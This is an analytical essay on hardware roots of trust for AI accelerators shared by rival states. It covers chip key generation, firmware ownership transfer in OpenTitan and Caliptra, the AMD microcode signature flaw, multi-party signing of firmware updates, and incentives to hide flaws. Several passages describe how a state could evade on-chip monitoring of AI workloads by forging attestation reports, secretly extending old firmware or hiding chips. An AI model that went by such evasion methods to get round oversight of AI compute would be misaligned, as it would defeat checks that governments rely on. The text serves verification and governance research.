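Crawford and Chadwick describe a closer precedent. In 1999, a worldwide monitoring organisation whose member governments did not trust one another began building a shared key system. They don't name the organisation, but it has sensors for the atmosphere, the oceans and vibrations in the earth, which suggests that it is the CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty.

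The planners wanted no single person to control any part of the system. They studied threshold signatures but rejected them, partly because remote monitoring stations would have struggled to run them. Several governments also wanted the US Digital Signature Standard, whose keys could sign but not encrypt, and no practical threshold version of it existed. Crawford and Chadwick report that the planners instead divided authority among people, requiring several operators to submit the same request before a central authority would certify a station's key. Cryptographers have since developed practical threshold versions of closely related signatures, so the lack of one is no longer an obstacle.

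The stations' own operators handle the keys at the other end. CTBTO's April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, covered generating key pairs and requesting and installing certificates. A host that kept a copy of its station's private key could sign false data, but to go undetected the data would also have to agree with what stations in other countries recorded. B has no comparable second source for checking the workloads in A's data centre.

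Electronic passports are a much larger system, and they have no shared root. Each country signs its passports with its own private key, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs a directory that helps countries exchange the matching public keys. Rivals can accept this because a border officer only needs to know that the issuing country vouches for the passport. If A signed its own chips, B would likewise know only that A vouches for them, which doesn't help if B suspects A of cheating.

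### A secret for every chip

A and B can't gather officers and cameras around each of a million chips, but they could endorse the whole batch fairly easily. Machines from both states could read every chip's public key on the production line, hash the keys in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash stands for the whole batch. A and B would sign that hash at a ceremony. Each chip could then prove that it belonged to the batch with a list of 20 hashes, which is enough for up to 2^20 (1,048,576) chips.

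The monitoring network did something similar by hand. A standard certificate request includes a signature proving that the device has the matching private key. Some of the network's buried detectors were too limited to produce one, so observers at the site took the public key directly from the detector, checked it and sent it to the key management centre.

Inspectors in a chip factory would also have to be sure that each key came from a chip and not a laptop. Comparing the number of chips with the number of keys would help, as would checking where the wires go.

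It is harder to be sure that nobody else knows a chip's private key. Even if the chip generates the key itself, its random numbers may be predictable. Some chips instead derive a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between their transistors. The maker can still keep a copy if it can read the secret during testing.

A and B could protect themselves against predictable numbers by adding their own. Say the chip picks 4 and outputs 2^4. A's and B's machines then privately send it 5 and 9, and the chip adds all three numbers to get its private key. The machines publish 2^5 and 2^9, so each can calculate what the chip's public key should be and reject the chip if it outputs anything else. Even if A rigged the chip to pick 4 every time, A wouldn't know B's 9 and so couldn't work out the private key. True2F, a 2019 design from researchers at Stanford and Google, uses this kind of joint key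 generation to protect people from login tokens with a backdoor.

This takes little effort and removes the danger of a rigged random number generator. Someone could still listen to the wire that carries B's number, and a trojan inside the chip could still leak the finished key. A and B can keep shares of the signing and endorsement keys on their own machines, but they still depend on the factory for each chip's secret.

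They could then both sign the batch. B's own list already shows which keys its machines saw, so B doesn't strictly need A's signature. But if a chip later reports a violation, the signature makes it harder for A to claim that B invented the key, and it gives other countries a reason to believe the report.

All of this has to happen while the chips are being made. If A's ten thousand accelerators are already in the data centre, their maker decided, before A and B had agreed on anything, who would endorse them and how they would get their secrets.

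## Can a buyer take the root of trust over from its vendor?

Some chips let a buyer replace the maker's keys after the sale, which engineers call ownership transfer. The owner is whoever controls which firmware the chip will run. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* explains that the owner takes control by installing the key that the device uses to check signatures, and doesn't need the intellectual property rights to the firmware. If A has bought such chips from a firm in B, it could keep the hardware and take away the firm's power to change the firmware.

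### What PC owners can already do

Secure Boot gives a PC's owner limited control over what the machine trusts. It uses a stored list of public keys to decide which start-up software to accept, and most PCs come with Microsoft's keys on the list. An owner can delete those and enrol their own, after which the PC will start only operating systems the owner has signed. But the motherboard's firmware does the checking, and the computer's manufacturer usually still signs that firmware. Deleting Microsoft's keys can also stop a graphics card from working, because the card's start-up code often carries a Microsoft signature.

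A PC's owner can also take ownership of its security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. This lets the owner set new passwords and create new keys for protecting stored data, but it doesn't replace the endorsement key that the module's maker certified at the factory.

### How OpenTitan changes hands

The open-source security chip OpenTitan goes much further. Its designers distinguish the silicon creator, whose keys go into the chip at manufacture, from the silicon owner, who signs everything that runs after the creator's start-up code. A chip can change owners during its life but keeps the same creator.

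A draft protocol from OpenTitan gives each owner several keys. The owner key is the owner's identity and vouches for the others. The unlock key gives the chip up, the activate key completes a takeover, and application keys sign firmware. Suppose a firm in B is both the creator and the first owner of a chip that A has bought:

1. The firm signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command identifies the chip and contains A's public key and the chip's current 64-bit nonce.
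2. The chip restarts, and the creator's code checks the command. The chip will now accept a new owner only if that owner is A.
3. A receives the chip and writes a configuration containing its own public keys into a spare page of memory. It signs the configuration with its owner key.
4. A loads firmware signed with one of its application keys and tries to start it. If that fails, the chip goes back to the old firmware and A can try again.
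5. A signs an activate command with its activate key and the chip's latest nonce. The chip replaces the firm's configuration with A's and locks.

The nonce changes after every successful command, so nobody can replay an old command. The firm could also unlock the chip for any new owner, but then a thief who intercepted the chip on its way to A could claim it first.

The draft describes the transfer as working "without assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer. Under an older specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the creator can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock one that somebody owns, so the firm can't use the transfer protocol to take the chip back from A. Under that specification, the chip also generates a new random secret for each owner, which gives it a new identity for attestation.

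### Two signatures on the same firmware

OpenTitan's creator signs the early code and its owner signs the rest. Caliptra, the open-source security block for larger processors, instead requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its own firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1.

The vendor burns a hash of its public keys into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. CHIPS Alliance explains that at start-up, read-only code compares this hash with the keys in the firmware file, and the chip won't start if they don't match. The fuses can also hold a hash of the owner's key, in which case the chip requires that owner's signature too. Otherwise, the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware file and puts a hash of it in its attestations, so someone has to read the attestations to notice that the wrong owner signed.

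If the vendor is in B and the owner is in A, neither could change this firmware alone. A could block an update it suspected, but it couldn't install its own version or repair a flaw without the vendor's signature.

Burning the owner's key into fuses also makes a chip hard to resell. To avoid this, Hillier and Zhang, two Nvidia engineers, wrote a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. In their design, the owner installs a key that disappears when the power goes off, unless the owner locks it in place with a second key. Whoever reaches a blank chip first can install a key. Hillier and Zhang accept that risk and rely on attestation to expose an impostor.

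Their specification also includes an override for repairs. If an owner has lost the locking key, the vendor can sign a challenge from the chip and wipe the owner's keys. Hillier and Zhang suggest letting owners turn this off, but vendors can choose not to offer the option. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, Caliptra's developers are building the system with a vendor override. This would help a cloud company that has lost a key, but it would also let a firm in B wipe A's keys from A's own chip, if the firm could exchange messages with the chip. A should be able to see from the attestations that its key was gone, but by then the chip would again accept firmware without A's signature.

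### What does the vendor keep?

Even a successful transfer leaves the vendor with several ways to influence the chip.

| What the vendor keeps | What it allows | What the buyer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed first code | Accept a hidden key or record false measurements | Inspect the code, but not change it |
| The key that signs the next layer | Replace the code that checks the owner's signatures | Control who can install updates, and look for changes in attestations |
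| The endorsement authority | Certify imitation chips or disown real ones | Keep its own list of genuine chips |
| Copies of secrets burned into each chip | Sign reports in the chip's name | Add a new secret after delivery, if the chip has room for one |
| Debug and return modes | Expose the chip's internals or remove the owner's keys | Turn them off, if the vendor permits it |
| Microcode updates | Change how a processor carries out its instructions | Refuse updates, and go without repairs |
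| Knowledge of the design | Find and use flaws before anyone else | Study the design, if it is open |

In OpenTitan, the key that signs the next layer is probably the most powerful item. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the creator can sign a new version of this layer after manufacture. The layer checks the owner's firmware and carries out ownership transfers, so a malicious version could ignore A's keys. The chip's attestation keys depend on a measurement of this layer, so the change would leave a trace, but only if the code that takes the measurement does so correctly. The documentation presents it as an advantage that a new owner has to trust only the creator, not previous owners. This helps someone buying a second-hand server, but A needs protection from the creator.

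A large buyer may be able to avoid this by having its keys installed earlier. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, either the creator or the owner may manage the main start-up keys that the factory installs. If A commissioned its own version of the chip, it could hold the keys that no later transfer can replace.

Open designs also omit some details that matter. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes an unlock code that the creator builds into the circuits before manufacture. The code is the same in every chip and isn't in the published design. It only takes blank chips out of their initial state, so it doesn't directly threaten a chip that A already owns. Other codes could matter later. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory tester programs the codes for moving a chip between stages of its life and for unlocking debugging during manufacture.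 Caliptra limits the danger by erasing its secrets before opening the debug port and by recording the debug state in its certificates.

Caliptra also has a partial remedy for copied secrets. Two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses let the owner add random values after delivery, and the chip mixes them with its factory secret to make a new signing key. A vendor that had copied the factory secret couldn't calculate the new key without those values. The vendor could still impersonate the chip while A was registering it, so A would need to connect to each chip directly on its own premises.

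The mixing could help B as well. If B's firm knows the factory secret and A knows only the added values, neither can work out the new key alone, provided the circuits work as specified. A and B would then have to agree to accept reports signed under the new key and to ignore the factory identity.

### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

Microcode is the firmware inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions, so it lies beneath the operating system and any key a PC's owner can enrol. According to *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode* (Chen and Ahn, 2014), a malicious update could alter existing instructions, including those for cryptography. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023) points out that manufacturers keep the details confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice such a change.

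AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD they had found a way around the check. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation. The processor hashes the public key that comes with an update to confirm that the key is AMD's, then hashes the update to check the signature. For both hashes, AMD used a function called CMAC, which is safe only against people who don't have its secret key.

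CMAC works through a file in blocks. It combines each block with a running value, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, then encrypts the result to get the next running value. Suppose that at some point in a genuine file the running value is 1001 and the next block is 0011, so the processor encrypts 1010. In a forged file, the running value at that point is 0110. The forger sets the next block to 1100, and the processor again encrypts 1010. If the rest of the file is unchanged, the final hash stays the same. A forger needs the CMAC key to calculate the running values, but every processor has to contain that key to check updates. Someone who extracts it from one chip can therefore forge updates for all the others that use it.

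The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. This let them forge public keys that passed as AMD's and write microcode that had the same signature as a genuine update.

According to AMD, an attacker with administrator access could use the flaw to defeat SEV-SNP, the feature meant to protect a virtual machine from whoever runs the computer. A has that access in its own data centre, so if B had relied on SEV-SNP to protect a safety test or a logger there, A could have interfered with it without help from AMD or the US government.

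An owner could not have fixed this by replacing the keys under its control. AMD had to change the check itself and sent a fix to its customers in December 2024. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and notes that a complete repair needs new firmware from the computer's manufacturer. B could at least insist on the repair, because AMD's attestation reports show whether a machine has it. A would still depend on AMD for the repair, and a future export ban could cut off that help.

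### Hygon's version of an AMD processor

The Chinese company Hygon is the closest real case of a rival country's firm putting its own keys on a foreign processor design. AMD agreed in 2016 to license its first Zen design to a Chinese joint venture, and Hygon's Dhyana processors appeared in 2018. The US government restricted exports to Hygon in June 2019. *A Deep Dive into Zen-based Hygon Dhyana Processors*, an unsigned review, estimates that AMD had received about $200 million of a planned $293 million by then. Hygon went further than a buyer in an ownership transfer, because it became the maker and could install its own keys at the factory.

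Hygon's processors, like AMD's, contain a small security processor. Jiang's *HYGON Secure Virtualization* describes how it manages a separate memory encryption key for each virtual machine, under a feature called China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Software inside a virtual machine can use Hygon's code library *csv-rs 0.1.0* to request an attestation report from the security processor. In *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest*, wojiaohanliyang (2024), a member of Hygon's developer group, proposed adding attestation for the third generation of CSV to a Chinese version of Linux.

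Chip Security Notes' *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* describes AMD's chain of endorsements, in which a root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a key for each chip, and the chip's key signs its reports. Hygon's code has the same three levels with a Hygon root key at the top, and its signing keys use the Chinese standard SM2 where AMD uses RSA and ECDSA. AMD's root key therefore can't endorse a Hygon chip, so Hygon's customers could ignore a false endorsement that the US government ordered AMD to sign.

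The overall structure still looks inherited from AMD. Hygon's code uses the same names as AMD's original scheme for several lower-level keys, including one that lets a machine's owner add its own endorsement. Hygon driver code in openEuler, another Chinese version of Linux, passes some commands to the existing driver for AMD's SEV. These similarities are in software, so they don't show how much of the security processor's circuitry, or of the fixed code it runs first, came from AMD. The microcode flaw goes back to Zen 1, the generation AMD licensed. It is unclear whether Hygon's chips share the flaw, because AMD's bulletin covers only AMD's products and Hygon has since developed newer generations.

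The Chinese state seems willing to tolerate this uncertainty. Its testing centre included Hygon on the 2023 list of "safe and reliable" processors. The listing suggests that a government can accept a rival's design for important work once a firm in its own country controls the keys. It doesn't prove that Chinese experts found the design clean, because China had few fast alternatives and wanted to support a domestic firm.

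### Why would the rival believe the new owner?

None of this would reassure the United States about a Chinese data centre full of Hygon chips. A Chinese firm would endorse the keys and could sign new firmware, and the Chinese government could compel or persuade it to cheat. In the example, A no longer has to worry about the vendor's keys, but A now controls the root of trust that B relies on to check A.

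A partial transfer is more useful to B. After A takes over an OpenTitan chip, the creator's code still measures A's firmware and configuration and uses the results to derive the attestation keys. A can load any firmware, but B can compare its measurement with that of the version both sides agreed on. This check works only while A can't alter the creator's code or extract the chip's secrets. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which A's government could attempt in its own laboratories.

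A therefore most wants to remove the vendor's remaining powers, but those powers are what let B believe the reports. Giving them to a firm in a third country would help only if both sides could rule out that an intelligence agency secretly controlled it, as the CIA and West Germany's BND controlled the Swiss firm Crypto AG.

A can't take over the root of trust in most existing accelerators. Nvidia fuses the H100's keys into the chip, and Petrie and Aarne warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that auditors may find it hard to verify firmware on a proprietary chip. They estimate that new accelerators with built-in security hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. A and B could use that time to design a chip in which neither is the sole creator, starting with the key that signs the layer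 beneath A's firmware.

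## Who signs the firmware, and what can one refusal do?

Suppose A and B have built such a chip, and it runs only firmware that both governments have approved. They will have to keep approving new versions, because even careful designs need repairs. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related open-source project, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. The chip therefore needs a rule for which repairs to accept. Its approvers are the states or blocs whose signatures count under that rule.

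### One update, step by step

Say there are five approvers, A to E, and the chips run version 7 of the firmware. B's engineers discover that a program can make the logger skip an entry.

1. B publishes corrected source code as version 8, along with the exact compiler, libraries and settings for turning it into firmware.
2. Each state reviews the code and compiles it on its own machines. The states then compare hashes of the results.
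3. If the hashes match, each state signs the hash with its own key.
4. Independent witnesses record the update in a public log and add their own signatures.
5. A loads the update. Each chip hashes it, counts the approvers' valid signatures, and checks the witnesses' signatures and the version number.
6. Once version 8 is running properly, the chip permanently refuses version 7.

Step 2 depends on a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Without it, harmless differences such as timestamps would keep the hashes from matching, and B could publish clean source code while hiding a backdoor in the firmware file.

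Reproducible builds already work on a large scale. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had started blocking new packages that testers can't reproduce. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of builds for the next release have been reproduced, although Gevers expects some exceptions.

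Rebuilding is less reliable when developers haven't recorded how they made the original file. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt packages from four public software collections using only the information available there. Depending on the collection, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the originals closely enough to count as verified. The main obstacle was finding the exact source code. A and B would avoid this by publishing full instructions with each version.

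The governments should also archive the build tools, in case they later disagree about an old version. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when tested earlier. They could no longer compile 17% of them, mostly because some component had disappeared, but 94% of the rest still came out identical.

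Matching hashes show that the firmware came from the published source code, but not that the source code is free of backdoors. They also do not expose a backdoor in a compiler that all five states use, because the compiler would put the same malicious code into every copy. Programmers can partly address this by building the compiler itself with several unrelated compilers and comparing the results.

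Step 3 uses separate signatures instead of a threshold signature because they show who signed, as *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out. That matters if an update turns out to be malicious. The check that Petrie and Aarne propose for the chip takes only a few lines of code. It ignores signers who aren't on the chip's list, counts each approver once, and stops when it has enough valid signatures.

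Requiring several signatures also limits the damage if someone breaks into one approver's systems. In 2008, an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat got valid signatures on malicious versions of a login program, apparently without stealing the key (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*). On a shared chip, the same break-in would yield only one of the required signatures.

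### Old versions and secret versions

Version 7 still has valid signatures after the states discover its flaw, so A could reinstall it and use the flaw to hide jobs. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can go up but never down. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) lists fuses, which a chip can burn but can't restore, among the ways to store this number.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes asking owners to raise the minimum version the chip will accept when they install new firmware. A might ignore such a request, so a shared chip should raise the minimum itself, and only to the version it is already running. That limit guards against an attack described in The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, in which an attacker pushes a version number so high that a device rejects every later update.

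Rollback protection can't make A install version 8. A controls the building and can stop the update from reaching the chips, which Samuel and colleagues call a freeze attack. Attestations would show B that the chips still run version 7, if B knows the chips exist.

The public log deals with a different danger, that enough approvers secretly sign a special version for one data centre. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed making devices reject any update that a large group of independent witnesses hasn't also signed. The witnesses publish what they sign, so anyone who uses a malicious version risks exposure even if no witness recognises the backdoor. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds.

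*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) combines witnesses with reproducible builds in a design close to what A and B need. A minimum number of developers approve each release, independent machines repeat the build, and the witnesses add the release to a single public history. With more than a hundred machines checking, each spent about five minutes per software package.

The history stays consistent as long as fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest. Suppose there are 100 witnesses and each entry needs 67 signatures. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members. If at most 33 witnesses are dishonest, at least one honest witness belongs to both groups and would refuse to sign two conflicting histories.

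Publishing a repair also shows attackers the flaw before every data centre has installed the new firmware. The witnesses could first log a commitment to the firmware and publish the code a few weeks later. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) avoids delaying releases by having monitors repeat the builds afterwards. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but a bad version on A's chips might copy A's best model within a day.

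### How many signatures should an update need?

The log can expose an abusive update, but it can't block one that has enough signatures. If k of n approvers with equal votes must sign, then n − k + 1 refusals block an update, because they leave only k − 1 possible signatures.

| Rule | Refusals that block an update | States that the others can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
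| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |

No choice of k, the number of signatures required, prevents both single-state vetoes and changes imposed on a state without its consent. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any one state can block a firmware change. Under a 4-of-5 rule, blocking a change takes two states, but four can impose one on the fifth. Aarne and Petrie worry that such a coalition might slow down a type of chip that one state relies on, perhaps to make that state share its technology.

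Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block an update alone. If an update needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one too few. Suppose an update needs eight of ten votes, so three votes can block it. If A and B have three votes each and four smaller countries have one each, A or B can block an update alone, and any three of the smaller countries can block one together.

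If A and B are the only approvers, both have to sign, because a 1-of-2 rule would let either rewrite the firmware alone. Voting becomes possible only when other countries join, and then alliances matter more than the number of members. If C, D and E usually side with B, a 4-of-5 rule gives A little protection, because those four can approve firmware without A.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. A small adjustment within an agreed range might need a simple majority, and a new version of the whole system might need a larger majority. An update that changes who signs the next update needs the strictest rule. Otherwise, four states could sign an update that deletes the fifth state's key.

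### Firmware with an expiry date

The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the old firmware keeps working, which it can if the chip only reports on A's workloads. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient in that case, since the attestation shows which version is running and B can decide how much to believe it.

A chip that enforces rules needs more than this. A state could wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules and then be the only one still able to break them. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a scheme with an expiry date:

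- Every approver has to sign each new version.
- Each version works for a limited time, perhaps three months. The chip then locks until its owner installs a newer version.
- If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with shorter lifetimes, perhaps a month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and letting later updates shorten or lengthen them as circumstances change.

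The chip then needs a clock that A can't set back. It could count its own working cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne point out that A could then leave some chips idle for three months and use the saved time to run version 7 after everyone else has updated.

### One approver refuses to sign

Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March. Early that month, B announces that it won't sign version 8 until the other states lift a trade restriction.

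Without extensions, every chip, including B's own, would lock on 1 April. B's threat is still credible if B depends on AI less than the others do. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which B has secretly found a way to keep its own chips running and can disable everyone else's by doing nothing.

If extensions are allowed, A, C and D can sign one that keeps the chips running for three more months, until 30 June. B can refuse again in June and every three months after that. Its refusal no longer stops the chips, but it still blocks any change to the firmware. Version 8 repairs the logger, so each extension also gives A another three months in which it could hide jobs. The other states might tolerate the delay for a while if version 8 only set a tighter limit on training.

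If A and B are the only approvers, a majority vote can't extend a version over one state's refusal, because a majority of two is two. They could let either state extend a version alone, but that creates a new opportunity to cheat.

### One approver secretly extends the old version

Now suppose a single signature is enough for an extension. All five states sign a version 9 that bans a training method they have found dangerous, and A installs it in its declared data centre. A has also reported 2,000 chips lost in transit. It secretly extends version 8 for those chips and keeps using the banned method. The chips can't detect that version 9 exists, and rollback protection doesn't help because they have never run version 9.

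If an extension needed a majority, A would have to find two accomplices. A majority rule is the simplest remedy Aarne and Petrie discuss, but it works badly in a small group because, with three approvers, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Attestation helps only with chips that B can query, which excludes any that A says it has lost.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number on everything it signed and would not sign two versions for the same period. If A hid signature 41, the other states would see its published signatures jump from 40 to 42. They leave the details to later research, and the idea is partly circular, because the approvers would need a mutually trusted device to protect the updates of their mutually trusted devices. A could also defeat the scheme by keeping a copy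 of its key on an ordinary laptop. Still, inspectors could examine five signing devices far more thoroughly than a million chips.

The public log looks more promising. If chips accept an extension only with the witnesses' signatures, A has to reveal the extension to use it. With 100 witnesses and a threshold of 67, A could keep it secret only by corrupting 67 of them. B still wouldn't know where the missing chips were, but it would know that someone was extending version 8.

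### Baselines and ratchets

When firmware expires, the chip could switch to a restrictive set of rules instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset. It might let existing AI models keep working but prevent large training runs, so a failed negotiation would halt research without shutting down hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights because no later update could take those uses away.

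The same permanence is also a weakness because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, nobody can repair a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. The baseline's level is also hard to choose, since a generous one leaves little for the agreement to control and a very strict one is almost the same as locking the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect early versions of the technology to have no baseline.

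A ratchet allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. Voluntary updates have nearly the same effect, because owners will install only versions that give them something they want. A ratchet would protect A from abusive rules later, but it would also stop the approvers from responding to a new danger or forcing owners to install a repair. It best suits an agreement that starts very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and permits more kinds of work as evidence of their safety accumulates.

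States might prefer a permanent ban on updates that disadvantage a particular country. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define such updates precisely enough for a chip to enforce the ban.

### Is the veto worth keeping?

Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the veto as a benefit. If chips lock whenever one approver refuses to sign, frontier AI development continues only while every major power consents. They think some people could defend this for a technology that might endanger everyone. They would apply the veto mainly to chips used for research and let other chips fall back on a baseline. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly presents expiring licences as a pause button for governments.

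This argument works only if chips stop when the approvers disagree. If the old firmware keeps running, a refusal blocks new safety rules instead, and the approver most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone. So A and B have to choose the default as carefully as the number of signatures. Stopping the chips favours the most cautious state, but gives the most bargaining power to whichever state would lose least from a shutdown.

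A veto does the most harm when a repair is urgent. If a flaw harms state A and benefits state B, A will want the repair and B can refuse it, perhaps because B's spies have known about the flaw for years. B may also have honest doubts, since a rushed repair written by A would be a good place to hide a new backdoor. The other approvers can't easily tell these motives apart. Meanwhile, other attackers may find the same flaw, probably with AI tools like those that found the 64 bugs.

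Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would help, but a chip can't distinguish a repair from a change in the rules. The approvers could agree in advance that any two of them may switch off certain commands for 30 days, while new code still needs everyone's signature. This would contain some flaws without letting those two install new software. The logger would have to be exempt, or two approvers could switch off the reports that the others rely on.

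A veto over new rules therefore seems tolerable if the old rules stay in force and a majority can extend them. A veto over repairs is much harder to defend. If an agreement allows one, it also needs other ways to check A's data centre while a known flaw is unfixed.

### A chip that nobody can update

Fixing the code permanently would remove the problem of who signs it, because nobody could install a secret version or hold up an update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes licence-checking blocks that would partly achieve this. Each accelerator would contain thousands of them, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and with the public keys built into its wiring. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

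The licences still expire, though, so their issuer keeps an off switch. The keys are also fixed, so if a thief copies the private keys, nobody can replace the matching public keys in existing chips, and if the holders lose every copy, the chips stop for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends backups in different places, a quorum of key holders and separate keys for different batches of chips.

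A fixed chip that only reports needs no licences and gives nobody an off switch. But any flaw lasts as long as the chip does, so A and B would have to find the flaws before manufacture. MacDonald and colleagues tested their system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, and it found 17 of them with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they ran the smaller model five times, 16 of the 25 issues they could match between runs appeared in only one run. A and B could repeat the search many times with better models and still miss something.

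They would therefore want to make as little code as possible unchangeable, perhaps only the code that measures the next layer of firmware and signs the result. A could then repair everything above that code without anyone's permission, as it could with an OpenTitan chip it had taken over, and B could judge each version by its measurement. If B rejected a version, A's chips would still work, and B would have to decide what to do about reports it no longer believed.

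## What if a government finds a flaw and keeps it?

A government that finds a flaw and tells nobody gives the others no warning, whereas an approver that refuses to sign a repair at least reveals that something needs repairing. Intelligence agencies that find flaws in ordinary products already choose between reporting them so that the maker can fix them and keeping them for spying. If only a rival uses the product, keeping the flaw secret poses little risk to their own country.

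When two governments share a root of trust, a flaw that one keeps secret can also be used against it. Suppose state A's engineers discover that a malformed request makes the chip sign any report. If A reports the flaw, the repair protects both states' chips, but A gives up a way to hide forbidden training. If A keeps quiet, it can forge reports from its own data centre, but state B uses the same chips and its engineers may find the flaw too. Similarly, a flaw that exposes secrets would let A copy B's models but leave A's own models open to theft.

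### When does secrecy pay?

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Count reporting the flaw as zero. If A keeps it, there is a probability q that B finds it independently and uses it first, which costs A a loss H. Otherwise A uses the flaw and, as with any other cheating, gains G if undetected or loses L if caught, which happens with probability c. The expected value of secrecy is:

(1 − q) × [(1 − c)G − cL] − qH

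Say G is 10, L is 40 and c is 10%, so the part in square brackets is 9 − 4 = 5. If H is 20 and q is 10%, secrecy is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and A keeps the flaw. If q is 40%, secrecy is worth −5 and A should report it.

| Loss if B uses the flaw first (H) | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, because only B uses the chip | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 60 | −1.5 | −8 | −21 |

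The numbers are invented, but they show why sharing a chip favours disclosure. Sharing raises H from roughly zero to a level that matters to A.

A may still have reason to keep the flaw. If it expects one forged report to give it a decisive lead, G might be 100, and A would then keep the flaw unless q exceeded 81%. A can't secretly repair the shared firmware, but it may be able to quietly block the dangerous requests before they reach its own chips. If that cut H from 20 to 5, A would again do better by keeping the flaw secret, even at q = 40%. Blocking requests works for a flaw that leaks A's secrets but not for one that forges reports, because the harm to A then comes from chips in B's buildings.

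Flaws in the silicon are the worst case. Nobody can repair them, so reporting one may end both sides' trust in every chip in use. If A values that outcome at −6 and secrecy at −5, it will prefer secrecy.

### What existing rules would require

The United States decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw it knows about. Its charter for these decisions, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A board drawn from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies weighs the arguments, and each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept. The charter also allows intermediate options, such as telling allies in secret or circulating a protective step without revealing the flaw.

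American agencies that relied on the shared chip would argue for disclosure. Others would reply that the exception is meant for flaws like this one, which offer a way into a Chinese data centre. The half-measures would let the government protect its own chips while leaving its rival's exposed.

Little public evidence shows how the board usually decides. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. Ten had first come up in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them for a time. The appendix doesn't give the number still withheld. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, loopholes let the government keep some flaws out of the review.

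China's rules on flaws in network products, which took effect in September 2021, give a product's maker two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also forbid anyone to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security.

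A Chinese firm that helped make the shared chip would therefore have to tell its government about a flaw within two days, but the rules would not require the government to tell anyone else. A Chinese researcher probably could not report a flaw to an international inspectorate unless the treaty made the inspectorate one of the chip's official makers.

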